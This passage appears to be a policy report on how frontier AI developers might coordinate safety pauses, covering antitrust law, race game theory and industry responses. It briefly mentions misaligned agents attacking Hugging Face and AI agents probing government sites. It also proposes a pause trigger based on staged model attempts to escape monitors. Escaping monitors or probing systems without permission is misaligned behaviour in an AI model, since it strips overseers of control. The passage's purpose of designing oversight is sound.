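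Outsiders, however, can have conflicts of interest too. According to 李, the working group considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers to SAFA. Both have the right expertise, but METR might then need accreditation from a body that Barnes advises, and Christiano would help set standards for a company he helps to oversee. Money can cause similar problems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, which is sharply critical of Anthropic, argues that researchers avoid criticising the company because its leaders fund so much of the field. It calls them "roughly its sole funder", which seems exaggerated given the variety of donors and government institutes, but the concern is reasonable.

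An adviser on a common standard should disclose who pays them and which companies they assess, and should not vote on rules that would bring work to their own organisation. They can explain how a draft would affect a small developer or the victim of an attack, but giving those groups a seat and a vote is better.

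## What competition law allows rival companies to agree on

Developers who agree not to release any model that fails a common test are also agreeing to keep products off the market. Such an agreement may violate American competition law, known as antitrust law, even when the companies mean well. Amodei acknowledged the problem in a September 2026 essay proposing that developers slow down together. He wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already made such a deal.

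### Which agreements are illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must first prove that there was an agreement, though an unwritten understanding between two competitors is enough. A company that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, even if it is responding to what its rivals do. OpenAI's pauses in training are therefore fairly safe legally if the company decided on them alone, but they would be much riskier if it had first got Anthropic to promise to pause too.

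Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", which means that they accept no justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Such agreements so rarely do any good that judges save time by condemning them all.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The benefits have to be real, and the companies can lose if a less restrictive agreement could have achieved them. When American Airlines and JetBlue defended an alliance in the northeastern United States, the court found that they lacked reliable evidence for the efficiencies they claimed and could have achieved them in other ways.

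Some products can't exist unless competitors cooperate. Football teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. That is why the Supreme Court used the rule of reason in 1984 to judge a college sports association's limits on televised games, though the association still lost.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Sherman Act, but only the DOJ can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and competitors, who can recover three times their losses. So a promise from federal officials not to sue removes only part of the risk.

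### The engineers' case

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule, so the Court didn't have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. An industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful, and if engineers needed protection from it, they had to ask Congress.

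An agreement among AI developers to slow down rests on a similar argument, that competition leads companies to take too many risks. The consumers suing them argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), and after the engineers' case they may not need to.

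Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a closely monitored pause because the risks from advanced AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. That is possible, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to count on it.

An agreement between developers is more likely to be allowed if they can explain how it helps competition. A shared safety test, for instance, lets customers compare the safety of models, which gives companies a reason to compete on safety. That argument is much harder to make for an agreement that limits how capable models may become.

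### Four agreements worked through

Suppose three of the largest developers are considering four agreements.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What raises the risk | What lowers it | How government could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about a weakness | Rule of reason; low risk | Mentioning prices, customers or launch dates | Sharing only technical details | Extend its cybersecurity guidance to AI |
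| Use a common test | Rule of reason; fairly low risk | Keeping the test from smaller rivals | Letting anyone use it, and each company act on its own score | Review the plan in advance |
| Release no model until it passes | Uncertain; high risk | Making every company stop when one fails | An objective test and an independent tester | Make passing a legal requirement |
| Cap the computing power used for training | Probably illegal per se | Covering models that pose no particular danger | Very little, without a change in the law | Impose the cap by law, or exempt it |

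If an AI developer tells its rivals that a certain kind of prompt gets past its safeguards, they can fix their own models, but the warning doesn't help anyone raise prices. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

The risk rises if A's engineer adds that the repair will delay A's next product until March, because the other companies then know when they will face new competition. Access to an unreleased model can reveal similar information even if nobody mentions a date. One reason to use a go-between is that it can remove such details.

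The agencies had a detailed rule for exchanges of this kind in health care until they withdrew it in 2023. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors, none of whom supplied more than 25%. Three AI developers could not meet these conditions, because there are too few of them and at least one would supply a third or more of the data. A three-month wait would also make many security warnings useless. Any version of the rule for AI safety would therefore need different conditions.

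**Using a common test.** The three developers agree to run the same 1,000 tasks and publish their scores, and each decides for itself what to do about a bad result. This agreement doesn't limit anyone's output. The main danger is that the test could shut out competitors, for example if only the three developers can get the software or if customers start to demand a certificate that small developers can't afford. Letting any developer take part on equal terms reduces that danger.

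**Refusing to release until a test is passed.** Under this agreement, the developers give up the freedom to decide when to sell a product. Felstead's 2025 paper compares four versions of a scheme for pausing dangerous work, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed two years earlier:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little risk.
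- The developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails. A court may well see this as an illegal limit on output.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another company's work.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

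Unlike in the contract and auditor versions, each developer in this example holds back only its own failing model, which helps the developers' case. A company that passes can sell as much as it likes. The developers could argue that they have set a minimum quality for a product, and their argument would be stronger if an independent body had chosen the passing level. They would still be taking a serious legal risk.

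**Capping computing power.** The three developers agree that none of them will use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model before July. This blocks a large training run even if the resulting model would have passed every safety test. A court could ask why the developers didn't agree on a test instead, but it might reject the cap without asking, because a cap closely resembles an ordinary limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would make an agreement legal if a court treated it as an output limit. It suggests that companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

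Felstead also points out that a pause holds only if companies commit to it, notify one another, allow checks and face consequences for cheating. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove that the companies had an agreement. Developers could make a cap legally safer by keeping it vague and unenforceable, but then it would probably not work.

### What counts as government permission

Government involvement helps most when it takes the decision away from the companies. If Congress required every large developer to pass a test before release, the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with each other.

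Government encouragement gives companies much less protection. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from government employees would not have given the companies immunity. The White House Accord makes the federal government less likely to sue over the six companies' meetings on standards, but it is not a law, so it can't stop a customer or a state from suing.

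The president may have a stronger tool in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies, with the president's approval, make voluntary agreements to help provide for the national defence and gives them a special defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further study. The government would have to show that a safety agreement served national defence, which seems easier for agreements about stolen model weights or cyberattacks than for those about flattery or bad medical advice.

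### Protection for joint research

Companies already have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. The Act covers running experiments, testing models and prototypes, and exchanging research results. It also covers organisations that develop standards.

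The Act guarantees that courts will judge a project under the rule of reason, though it doesn't make the project legal. Companies that notify the DOJ and the FTC can limit their damages to the actual loss. Suppose a court finds that an agreement cost ten million subscribers $2 a month for six months. The loss is $120 million, and the companies would normally owe three times that, or $360 million. If the Act covered their project and they had notified the agencies, they would owe $120 million. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they win.

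The Act fits a common test well and could also cover work on a shared weakness. But it guarantees rule-of-reason treatment only to companies that make or carry out a contract, and engineers who call a rival about an urgent problem usually don't have one. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or provide their products, so it wouldn't protect a promise to withhold a model. Felstead also doubts that it covers pauses in development.

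### What a business review letter offers

Companies can also ask the DOJ for a business review letter before they start a project. They describe the plan, and the department either replies that it doesn't currently intend to sue, replies that it will sue, or declines to say. In 2020, it concluded that a platform for licensing 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still make their own deals with customers.

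A favourable letter would be useful evidence of good faith, but it states only the department's present intention and doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. The process often takes months, which is fine for a standard test but too slow for a weakness that attackers are already using. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before.

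### The guidelines that have not returned

From 2000 to 2024, the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally presume lawful. One zone applied to companies that together had no more than 20% of the market. Another applied to joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

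The DOJ and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and offered no replacement. They argued that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes and that the text was out of date on technologies such as AI. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

The agencies' shorter policy statement from 2014 is still in effect. It reassures companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks, but it focuses on details such as an attacker's network address. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, argues that the statement doesn't adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.

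On 23 February 2026, the DOJ and the FTC asked the public what new guidelines should contain. A month later, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said the government wanted to give businesses clearer guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had apparently not published one by early December.

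Changes in leadership have probably contributed to the delay. Assefi's predecessor left in February, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the job in July, and by September Stanley Woodward was running the division. Woodward was considering guidance specifically on AI safety, but that hasn't been published either.

### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic has asked for legal clarity since at least 2023, when it told a federal agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. In 2026, Amodei went further and asked for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on limits as well as share information. The limits could cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

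It isn't clear how narrow that waiver would be. Permission to hold "safety conversations" would let companies discuss a cap but might not let them adopt one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An agency waiver would leave the companies open to private lawsuits, since only Congress can create a new exemption.

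OpenAI publicly took a different position. Altman said he would not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's Lehane said the three companies didn't need one for their current work together, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was talking about cooperation already under way, while Amodei was asking for permission for more ambitious cooperation.

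Several current and former officials think existing law is good enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, says legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products. Woodward offered to meet with any developer who had a concrete concern. Ferguson opposed the withdrawal of the guidelines but is suspicious of an exemption.

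*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without one. Smaller technology companies have objected that an exemption might strengthen their largest competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another objected to asking antitrust agencies to weigh safety against competition, because the agencies lack the expertise and the engineers' case arguably forbids it.

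The experts who consider existing law sufficient are persuasive about shared warnings and common tests, but their case is less useful to a developer that believes a cap is necessary. Kanter answers that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. If he is wrong, the companies would need a law, and an agency's assurance that ordinary cooperation is legal would not help them.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

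A safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they met certain conditions. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests amending the joint research Act to let companies limit output where doing so demonstrably reduces a risk. The limits would have to be temporary, open to review and agreed through a transparent process. He also suggests a separate exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on one that Congress passed for cybersecurity in 2015.

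The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, wants the agencies to restore the old safety zone for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to add one with a 25% limit for joint research. Companies that outgrew the limit would keep their protection for two more years. This could help start-ups, but the largest AI developers would almost certainly exceed either limit if they worked together. A safety agreement does more good when more of the leading companies join, but their combined market share is then more likely to exceed the limit.

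Another ICLE proposal would suit the leading developers better. It would protect data sharing between companies of any market share, provided an independent party ran the arrangement, combined or anonymised the data, left out current prices and business plans, and gave everyone access on equal terms. The go-between described earlier already meets most of these conditions, so developers could adopt them now without waiting for the agencies.

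The most detailed proposal is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced in July 2026. Just Security explains that the Act would protect information sharing and coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. A delay would have to address one of six listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or a substantial loss of human control over AI.

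Under the bill, the companies would have the burden of proving that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. They would also have to notify the DOJ before a coordinated delay. The DOJ could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, or a delay that was likely to make the danger worse.

These conditions address much of the worry about cartels. But a delay that reduces a risk can also give a company time to catch up with a competitor, so a plaintiff could almost always dispute that safety was the only purpose. The bill would also let companies begin after notifying the DOJ, without an independent finding that the danger was real. Requiring an outside assessor to confirm the danger and setting an end date for every delay would better protect the public and give honest companies stronger evidence of their purpose.

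### European and British law

An American waiver would not bind authorities in Europe, where all the leading developers sell their products. European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition, but it has a written exception for those that promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefits, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains. The EU also has a safe harbour, revised in 2023, for joint research between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, but it doesn't cover ordinary agreements to limit output. British law has a similar ban and exception. In 2023, the UK's competition authority published guidance on environmental agreements that lets companies count the benefits of fighting climate change for all UK consumers and invites them to discuss their plans informally with it. The guidance doesn't cover AI, but it shows how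 an authority can take account of benefits to people who never buy the product.

### How much is law and how much is fear

The main obstacle to sharing warnings and using common tests is fear of breaking competition law. But members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about weaknesses since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models that summer. Felstead wants more legal protection for safety cooperation, but thinks courts would probably uphold most of it.

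Even so, employees of several leading developers have said in private that their lawyers' worries about antitrust are a central reason they don't cooperate more, according to Just Security. A researcher who needs weeks of legal review before calling a rival may decide not to bother. Officials have also sent mixed signals. In April, Assefi said he was open to "creative solutions", but when asked about the companies' joint work against copying, he said his division monitored cooperation in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

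The consumers' lawsuit gives cautious lawyers another reason to worry. According to Stan, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. That argument could discourage other executives from asking the government for help.

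The case may still be weak. Endorsing a slowdown in public is different from agreeing who will slow down, by how much and for how long. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something. But even a successful defence can take years and cost a lot of money. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The law itself is the obstacle to an agreement to cap computing power. Better guidance might reassure companies that the DOJ would not sue, but customers and states still could. A binding promise to withhold models that fail a test carries less legal risk than a cap, but still some. Developers could reduce that risk by having an independent body run the test and letting each company decide whether to release its own model.

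Companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse when they don't want to share a finding. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation too. An outside adviser who hears that antitrust law prevents a particular safety project should ask which part is the problem, whether the company could drop it, and whether the company has asked the DOJ. Woodward has offered a meeting, so not asking is harder to justify.

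## Why rival companies race, and what makes an agreement to slow down hold

Changing competition law would not be enough to make a pacing agreement work. Under such an agreement, developers slow the development or release of more capable models, but each gains if the others slow down and it doesn't. A simple game shows how strong the temptation to break the agreement is and how an outsider can weaken it.

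### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model. Each can test it fully, or skip some tests and launch early. The numbers measure how well each company does after counting sales, accidents and lawsuits.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A skips | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had tested. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise gains 2 by breaking its own.

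Now suppose they sign an agreement to test. An auditor detects a breach with probability p, and a detected breach costs the company F, so cheating costs p × F on average. If the rival keeps the agreement, cheating pays 7 − p × F and keeping it pays 5. If the rival cheats, cheating pays 2 − p × F and keeping the agreement pays 1. Keeping it is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does once:

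p × F > 2

At that point, neither company has to trust the other.

| Penalty (F) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 4 | Above 50% |
| 8 | Above 25% |
| 20 | Above 10% |

An auditor's value depends on whether it raises the chance of detecting cheating above the critical level. With a penalty of 4, raising that chance from 5% to 20% doesn't change what either company does, because both still do better by cheating. Raising it from 40% to 60% makes the agreement hold. Between 25% and 50%, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one may keep the agreement while the other cheats.

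Auditors can also accuse an honest company by mistake. If that happens with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 2. With a penalty of 4 and a 10% chance of a false accusation, the chance of detection has to be above 60%.

Without a penalty, even an auditor that catches every breach won't deter cheating, which is a weakness of the White House Accord. Ending the agreement after a detected breach can serve as the penalty in place of a fine, because the company that cheated then gets 2 instead of 5 in every later round. It loses 6 over two such rounds, so a detection rate above one third would be enough to deter it. This works only if later rounds matter to the company. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little to fear from losing its rivals' cooperation.

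A third developer, C, can undermine the agreement by staying out and skipping its tests. Suppose C takes customers from any company that tests, lowering its payoff by 2. A and B now get 3 each if both test, so cheating gains 4 instead of 2, and p × F has to exceed 4. A penalty of 4 is no longer enough even if the auditor catches every breach. If C lowers the payoff by 4 instead, A and B get only 1 each by keeping the agreement and 2 each without one, so they have no reason to sign. An auditor inside A and B can't fix this. They need C to join, a law that binds C, or a lead so large that C can't take many of their customers.

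### What the research on AI races assumes

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that only one team can win. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the less of it the winner has done, the more likely a disaster is. The model has no agreements or penalties. In it, extra teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can information about the teams' capabilities, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to do less safety work.

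That result matters to assessors who work inside several companies, because reporting whether a company kept an agreement makes breaches more likely to be detected, but revealing how capable its next model is may speed up the race. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before was valuable to the public, but rivals also learned from it how quickly they would have to move.

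Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assume that people can change the payoffs. They name five things that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the game:

- a larger benefit when everyone cooperates (the 5)
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 1)
- a smaller gain for a company that cheats alone (the 7)
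- a worse result when everyone cheats (the 2)

The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate. Trust becomes useful once other changes have made cooperating a company's best choice when the others cooperate. It doesn't solve the original game on its own, because A does better by skipping tests even when it is sure that B will test.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues studied races with many rounds, in which a careless company risks both a setback and punishment. They found that if the race can be won soon, companies that ignore safety are bound to win, and society is worse off. In a longer race, regulation can do more harm than good. If AI is now speeding up AI research, companies may be moving towards the shorter, more dangerous kind of race.

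In Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, as Felstead describes it, a developer pauses work on any model that fails a safety test, and other developers are told and pause work on similar models. The developer then investigates and reduces the danger, and work resumes when the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Because rivals stop too, a developer loses less ground by reporting a failure. But the scheme depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model, and METR found Anthropic's tests for research automation inadequate as recently as May 2026.

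### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI explains that Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. In the game, this is a promise to test no matter what the rival does. It protects the public from one company's models but leaves the rival free to get the payoff of 7.

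Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. One executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that expects a payoff of 1 reasons this way.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own view, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A commenter under the LessWrong copy quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which developers would delay a model "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had carried an unstated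 condition about what other companies did.

The old policy was badly drafted if careful readers could disagree about whether it depended on what rivals did. A company that wants to make a conditional promise should state what its rivals must do and who will judge whether they have done it.

Anthropic came closer to this in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead lists its conditions: several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. The agreement would also need to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

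A conditional promise, to slow down only if rivals do, protects a company from slowing down alone. But if every company waits for the others to start, none of them slows down. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

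### The calls for a slower pace

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down together. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools. In early September, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards, as quoted in Sloan (2026), *Pacing consensus*. Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

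On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive gave the idea its best-known form. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, which he thought made little sense in 2023. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

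1. Every leading developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

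Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down. In the game, that step raises the chance that a breach of any later agreement would be detected. It makes sense to take it first, because companies can't rely on limits they can't check.

Within about nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But their leaders meant different things by it:

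- Altman agreed that developers should "pace the frontier" and promised to match the first step. He later stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
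- Hassabis saw the essay as pointing towards the "right path forward". He connected it to his proposed standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.
- Zuckerberg disagreed. He told the companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article.

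Musk's version wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. None of the replies said how much any company would slow down or for how long.

Some critics thought Amodei was the wrong person to make the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can protect the leading company, which is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits but doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

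### What developers have done since

In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time and expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). During a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

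Anthropic says that no incident prompted the six-week delay in training its next model, and that it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready by January. The delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Freedom Bunker points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The prospectus described the delay as a way to protect the model's weights from theft, while the November essay described it as part of a broader effort to slow down. Both explanations can be true, but the delay is weaker evidence of restraint if Anthropic needed it anyway for security.

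Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors is the only step aimed directly at AI that improves itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if losing control of AI took six more generations of models, Anthropic's wait would delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same method, the longer wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures overstate the delay because they assume that all progress stops during each wait, while people and older models would keep working.

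Companies also kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Freedom Bunker also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The simplest version of the game predicts that no company will slow down alone, which doesn't fit this record perfectly. OpenAI's pauses are easiest to explain, because they followed incidents that harmed OpenAI itself. Such incidents make skipping tests less attractive even without an agreement. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, as the game predicts, no company has slowed down long enough to clearly give up its position.

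### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the promises to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February.

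The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster. They are unlikely to agree on a remedy, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular rule.

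In his second essay, published 12 days after the statement, Amodei defends the strategy the statement attacks. He argues that a successful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes.

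In the game, his argument amounts to adding a reward for testing. A reward greater than 2 would make testing the better choice for both companies without any agreement. Competition for staff may well be enough to spread an easy practice, such as publishing a report, but there is little sign that it can make a company accept a long delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that Amodei weakens the case for racing to first place by conceding that a company can lead by example without being there.

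Other critics want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop without waiting for anyone. Häggström supports this position, called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), and the writer Scott Alexander has argued against it. In the game, a company that stops alone gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 7. But stopping alone makes sense if the shock would lead governments or rivals to act, or if a company believes its own work could destroy the world and that it should stop regardless of what the others do. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

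### Distrust and unclear triggers

Outsiders can help most with distrust and unclear triggers. OpenAI complains that it doesn't know its rivals' standards, and an assessor can partly solve that problem. METR's team at Anthropic could use computing records to check whether a new model did any research on its successors in its first 14 days. It could then publish a yes or no, which would tell rivals little about what the model can do. If the team at OpenAI checked a similar promise, each company would learn whether the other had kept its word.

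Unclear triggers give every company an excuse to keep going. OpenAI proposes basing thresholds on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models, according to The Free Press Journal. That is a reasonable principle, but it needs much more detail before anyone could enforce it. An outside researcher could draft a clause like this:

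- **Trigger:** an assessor the developer didn't choose runs 100 staged attempts by the newest model to escape its monitors, and the monitors catch fewer than 95.
- **What stops:** that developer trains no more capable model and stops using the newest one for AI research.
- **What ends the pause:** the monitors catch at least 95 of 100 new attempts.
- **Who decides:** three assessors settle any dispute within seven days.
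- **Time limit:** the pause ends after 90 days unless they renew it.

Drafters should also check how often such a clause would stop a safe company by accident. A monitor that catches 95% of attempts on average would fail this test about 38% of the time by chance. Testing with more attempts and setting the passing score below the monitor's expected performance would make false alarms rarer. The clause stops only the company that fails, which limits the legal risk.

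Outsiders can also convene the talks. Anthropic said in June that it would organise conversations with other developers, researchers and governments, but rivals may distrust a host that competes with them. A university or nonprofit could invite them instead, with an antitrust lawyer present and a draft clause to discuss.

### China, investors and governments

Chinese developers are the third company in the game. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker, he also says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a six-week pause would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead. Fear of China is therefore a better argument against a long American pause than against a short one. Independent measurements of the gap would show how long a pause could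 safely last.

Outside researchers can't check training runs in China without permission, so a wider agreement needs governments. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, and in his second essay Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. But according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Researchers from both countries could start with something less threatening, such as agreeing on what counts as a serious incident.

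Investors are hard for outsiders to influence. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that staying at the frontier required a continuous, overlapping series of releases. Yet its shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay described the delay. Investors evidently didn't panic, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the prospectus had already mentioned a delay. Assessors can help a little by confirming that a pause was a planned precaution and not a sign of hidden trouble.

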